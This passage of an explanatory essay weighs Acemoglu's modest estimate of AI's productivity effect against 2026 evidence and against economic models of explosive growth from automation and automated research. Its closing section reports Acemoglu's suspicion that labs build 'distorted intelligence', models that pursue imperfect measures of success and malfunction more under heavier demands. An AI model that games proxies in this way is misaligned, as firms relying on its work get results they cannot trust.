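| 17.1% (Aghion and Bunel) | 5.2% | 15% | 46% |

As before, these gains assume that workers can move to other tasks.

The table treats the share and the saving as independent, but they would probably rise together. A firm that would not install AI to save 27% of a worker's time might install it to save 64%, so larger savings raise the profitable share. Better models can do more tasks, which raises exposure. Economists who expect AI to improve a lot within ten years therefore have reason to raise three of the four inputs. Acemoglu's estimate is low largely because he bases all three on the technology and costs of 2022 to 2024.

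### Evidence on hard tasks

Acemoglu's lower estimate, 0.53%, depends on his argument that AI will save little on tasks without a clear measure of success. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones.

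Both could be right, since models may be improving at open-ended work and improving even faster at other tasks. Acemoglu's estimate depends on whether the cost saving on hard tasks will stay near the 7% he assumed. METR's result makes that less likely, but its tasks are largely in software, and a higher test score does not necessarily mean a cost saving.

Merali's experiment is closer to ordinary office work. Experts graded the submissions, many of which were analyses and reports with no single right answer. On the tasks that needed no other software, people without AI scored 3.5 out of 7 on average, while the best models working alone scored above 6. That is better than the average performance Acemoglu had expected of AI on hard tasks. But people who worked with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the best models did worse than the models did alone. The tasks took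 only 26 minutes on average and involved much less context than diagnosing a persistent cough.

The total depends less on the split between easy and hard tasks than on the share of tasks affected. If the saving on easy tasks rose to 64% and the saving on hard ones stayed at 7%, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% if AI saved 64% on both. Hard tasks would matter more if they prevented the use of AI in large parts of the economy, because that would limit the share of tasks affected.

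### Productivity so far

AI has spread quickly. According to census surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives believed. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that continues, a formula based on cost savings will miss part of the effect.

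*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), groups US industries by their exposure to AI. Labor productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have stayed fairly steady over time. If AI were already having a large effect, growth in the most exposed industries should have sped up relative to the others.

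Soto and colleagues suggest several reasons why gains in experiments may not show up in these data. A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for other parts of the firm. Productivity gains from major technologies have also tended to come years after the investment. Output is also hard to measure, especially in services, where statisticians often infer it from revenue. If AI leads a firm to cut its prices, its output can appear to fall.

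Other analyses are similarly inconclusive. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures, found that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust when the bureau changed its assumptions about when AI became widespread. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, which in 2023 had forecast large gains, found about a 30% improvement in two specific uses but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

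US productivity growth has picked up in recent years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

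A small effect by 2026 is consistent even with the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of labor tasks and that people used it for 10% of the work in those tasks. With their starting values for the savings, AI would have raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024. This gain would be hard to detect because TFP normally grows by about 1% a year in their model. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

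## What the formula leaves out, and the case for explosive growth

Even with Aghion and Bunel's larger inputs, the formula yields a one-time saving on work that people already do. It holds constant how good other machines are, which tasks exist, how fast science advances and how much labor the economy has. If AI changes any of these, better measurements of exposure or cost savings will not capture the effect.

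### Machines that keep improving

Acemoglu leaves out gains in work that machines already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. That reason applies more to chatbots than to AI in general, since engineers also use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to train robots and detect credit card fraud.

Capital earns 43% of income in the private business sector, so by Hulten's theorem, making all machine work 1% more productive raises TFP by 0.43%. If AI made all machine work 1.5% more productive over ten years, the gain would match Acemoglu's entire estimate.

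In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied how much of past US growth came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine costs no more than the worker. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity because the two costs are equal at that point. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people.

They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. The gap is 3.6 points across private business and 9.5 points in the computer industry. They also calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most growth therefore came from giving more tasks to machines that kept improving.

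These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

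Acemoglu's formula counts a saving when AI takes over a task, but no improvement after that. Labor in the tasks he expects AI to affect accounts for about 2.5% of all spending. If AI did all of this work and then improved 3% a year faster than people, TFP would rise by a further 2.5% × 3%, or about 0.075%, each year. That is slightly more than the annual gain in his ten-year estimate. The gains would continue after the ten years, but they would shrink as these tasks' share of spending fell.

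### New tasks

Acemoglu leaves out useful new tasks because he doubts that the AI industry is trying to create them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, an interview for Fortune, that Acemoglu still thinks large gains would have to come from such tasks, with AI letting workers do things they could not do before. He compares this to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

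But new tasks do not always raise output. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, each additional essential task can hold up production. They therefore model inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. If AI's new products are mostly of this kind, they are still cost savings, but much larger than the 27% Acemoglu took from experiments.

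### AI as an investment

Many of the tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed require software that nobody had written when the raters judged the tasks. National statisticians count the work of building that software as investment. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) start from this investment instead of from tasks.

One model divides the economy into an upstream sector, which produces software, research, designs and other business knowledge, and a downstream sector that uses them. In this model, AI raises productivity in two ways. First, it makes the upstream sector more efficient, which raises national productivity in proportion to that sector's size. Second, the downstream sector then has more and better software per worker, which makes its workers more productive.

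Their central estimates are that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Acemoglu holds the number of workers fixed, so his GDP gains of 1.16% to 1.56% are also gains in labor productivity, but they come to only 0.12 to 0.16 points a year. The two approaches overlap, so adding their results would count some gains twice.

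The estimate is high partly because the upstream sector is already large. Software production and delivery make up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production did not reach that share until the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI is already visible in US statistics. Labor productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and they attribute half of the increase to software and software research. But most of the later period came before ChatGPT, and much of the software had nothing to do with generative AI. Carollo and colleagues, who study generative AI specifically, attribute the recent pickup to earlier causes. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, and the software figures do not show how much of software's contribution would have happened anyway.

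### Faster research

Acemoglu sets aside AI's effect on science because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. But specialized models can already do parts of research. Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, which solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold.

Automating part of research may not speed up the whole by much, because people still have to do the rest. For example, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

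More research also takes a long time to raise productivity. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research also grows by 5%. That raises annual TFP growth from 1% to at most 1.05%. In their extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI. If that increase lasted for decades, it would raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher.

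They call these effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI. They choose the gains from AI for each scenario, so those inputs already include any gains from AI that helps to improve AI. The small research effect is not evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, because the model does not contain one.

### How growth could explode

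The formula also treats total labor as fixed, and the case for explosive growth begins by dropping that assumption.

In a standard growth model, output depends on capital K and labor L roughly as

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is the level of technology. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. The next doubling requires twice as much investment and again adds 32%. Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone cannot sustain growth.

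Now suppose that AI and robots can do everything workers do. Companies can then build a workforce in the same way as they build other equipment, and labor is no longer a separate input:

Y = A × K

Doubling capital now doubles output. Part of the extra output buys more machines, including more AI workers, and these add as much per dollar as the previous ones did. If the economy invests a fraction i of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, it grows at the rate

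g = i × A − δ

Jones and Tonetti use an investment rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and $2.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output, so A, the annual output per dollar of capital, is 0.4. With these values, growth is 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Replacing all labor would let the economy grow without more workers, but at an ordinary rate. Growth of 30% would require either raising A to 1.75, which means making machines more than four times as productive, or investing a far larger share of output.

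Automated research could provide that improvement. Higher output would pay for more research, research would raise A, and a higher A would raise output again. Because A would keep rising, growth would speed up each year. This second loop can still fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research does.

Four groups of economists have worked out versions of this argument, with different conditions:

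- In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones find that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If tasks are complements, however, growth can remain steady even when automation is nearly complete, and bottlenecks in research can prevent an explosion.
- Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They expect the push to come from a workforce that companies can expand by investing, from how quickly that workforce would grow, and from the jump in output when many tasks change hands at once. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none of this decisively rules out explosive growth. Their result applies to AI that can replace human labor broadly.
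- GATE is a model from the research group Epoch AI in which investment in AI leads to automation, and automation to growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which Epoch AI counts as explosive, requires about 50% to 70%.
- Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues cite their work as an example of explosive acceleration that their own model cannot produce.

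GATE's result for partial automation is less extraordinary than it sounds. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does 30% of labor tasks, and GDP grows 15.4% in 2030. Growth is this fast because AI takes over so many tasks within a few years. With σ at 0.5 and no additional capital, making 30% of tasks free would roughly double output, which would take about four years at 20% growth a year. After that, growth could stay high only if AI took over more tasks or investment rose.

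### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti accept both loops but expect them to work slowly. They set σ at 0.3, so the tasks that still need people limit output severely. They calculate that even with σ at 0.5, doing all the work of today's software at no cost would raise US GDP by only about 2%, because software accounts for only 2% of GDP.

They also consider unlimited productivity in half of all labor, roughly everything people do at a computer. That labor accounts for a third of GDP, and the gain is only 18%. But the calculation holds output in all other tasks fixed, so the people whose work AI has taken over do nothing else. If labor and capital could move freely to the remaining tasks, the gain would be 78% at the same σ. Much of the apparent strength of the weak links therefore comes from assuming that these workers stay idle.

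For the long run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which output pays for research and research improves the machines. They run it once with machines improving as they have in private business, and once with all machines improving as they have in the computer industry:

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
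| Initial growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

Infinite income is impossible, of course, and only marks the point where the equations stop describing an economy.

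The strength of the feedback comes down to a number, Φ. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. For private business,

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

The 1/3 means that 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 1/3%. A 1% larger stock makes people 0.5% more productive and machines 4.13% more productive. The 0.57 is capital's income divided by labor's. For the computer industry, Φ is 2.06.

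In the private business result, Φ is just below 1, so growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only in the distant future. If capital's share of income settled at 38% instead of 36%, Φ would be 1.01 and growth would explode. The firmer conclusion is that growth takes decades to speed up, whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1.

The timing depends on how fast machines improve and on σ, which economists have not measured well for tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and cite estimates for occupations, some below 1 and some above. The weak-link papers are not independent, because Charles Jones is an author of all of them.

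Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers in their March 2026 draft as preliminary. By July, Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited 13% growth by 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, up from nearly 10%. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in November.

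### Skeptics who expect more than Acemoglu

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer that it probably will not. They are not skeptical about the technology. They write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. But they think that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years would require five things to be true at once:

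- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their spending to personal services, scarce materials and other things that AI cannot make abundant.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

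The second condition is Baumol's cost disease again. The fifth seems too strict for a short burst of growth. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4% with almost no contribution from faster research in the rest of the economy, although AI might not improve that quickly unless it automated AI research.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast. They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning would not prove their larger claim, because they could win even if growth reached double digits, such as 12%.

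US growth is now about 2%, so their baseline implies an extra 2 to 3 percentage points a year, more than ten times the GDP effect Acemoglu estimated. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. That looks closer to Acemoglu's result, but the two are not directly comparable, because constant growth in their model already includes continued automation at the historical pace, while Acemoglu compares an economy that uses AI with one that does not.

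### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has not revised his estimate. According to Lichtenberg, in June 2026 he expected AI to raise TFP by roughly 0.55% and GDP by 1% or 1.5% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. These figures are close to his published results that assume smaller savings on hard tasks. The MIT Stone Center still listed his estimate as 0.66% in November.

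He told Fortune that large productivity gains from automation are possible but harder to achieve than people assume. Machines have to be much cheaper or better than workers, and the cost of fitting them into a business can use up the savings.

In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI, which the economist Joshua Gans answered and collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" and says that current models have impressive capabilities. But he suspects that the labs are creating "distorted intelligence", meaning models that pursue imperfect measures of success and malfunction more often as people demand more of them. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that confining AI to safe uses, as Acemoglu proposes, would hold back experimentation.

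If Acemoglu is right about distortion, firms will trust AI with fewer tasks and spend more on checking its work, which would support his low figures for task exposure and cost savings. Distortion would also make automated research less reliable. But he presents his claim about distortion only as a suspicion.
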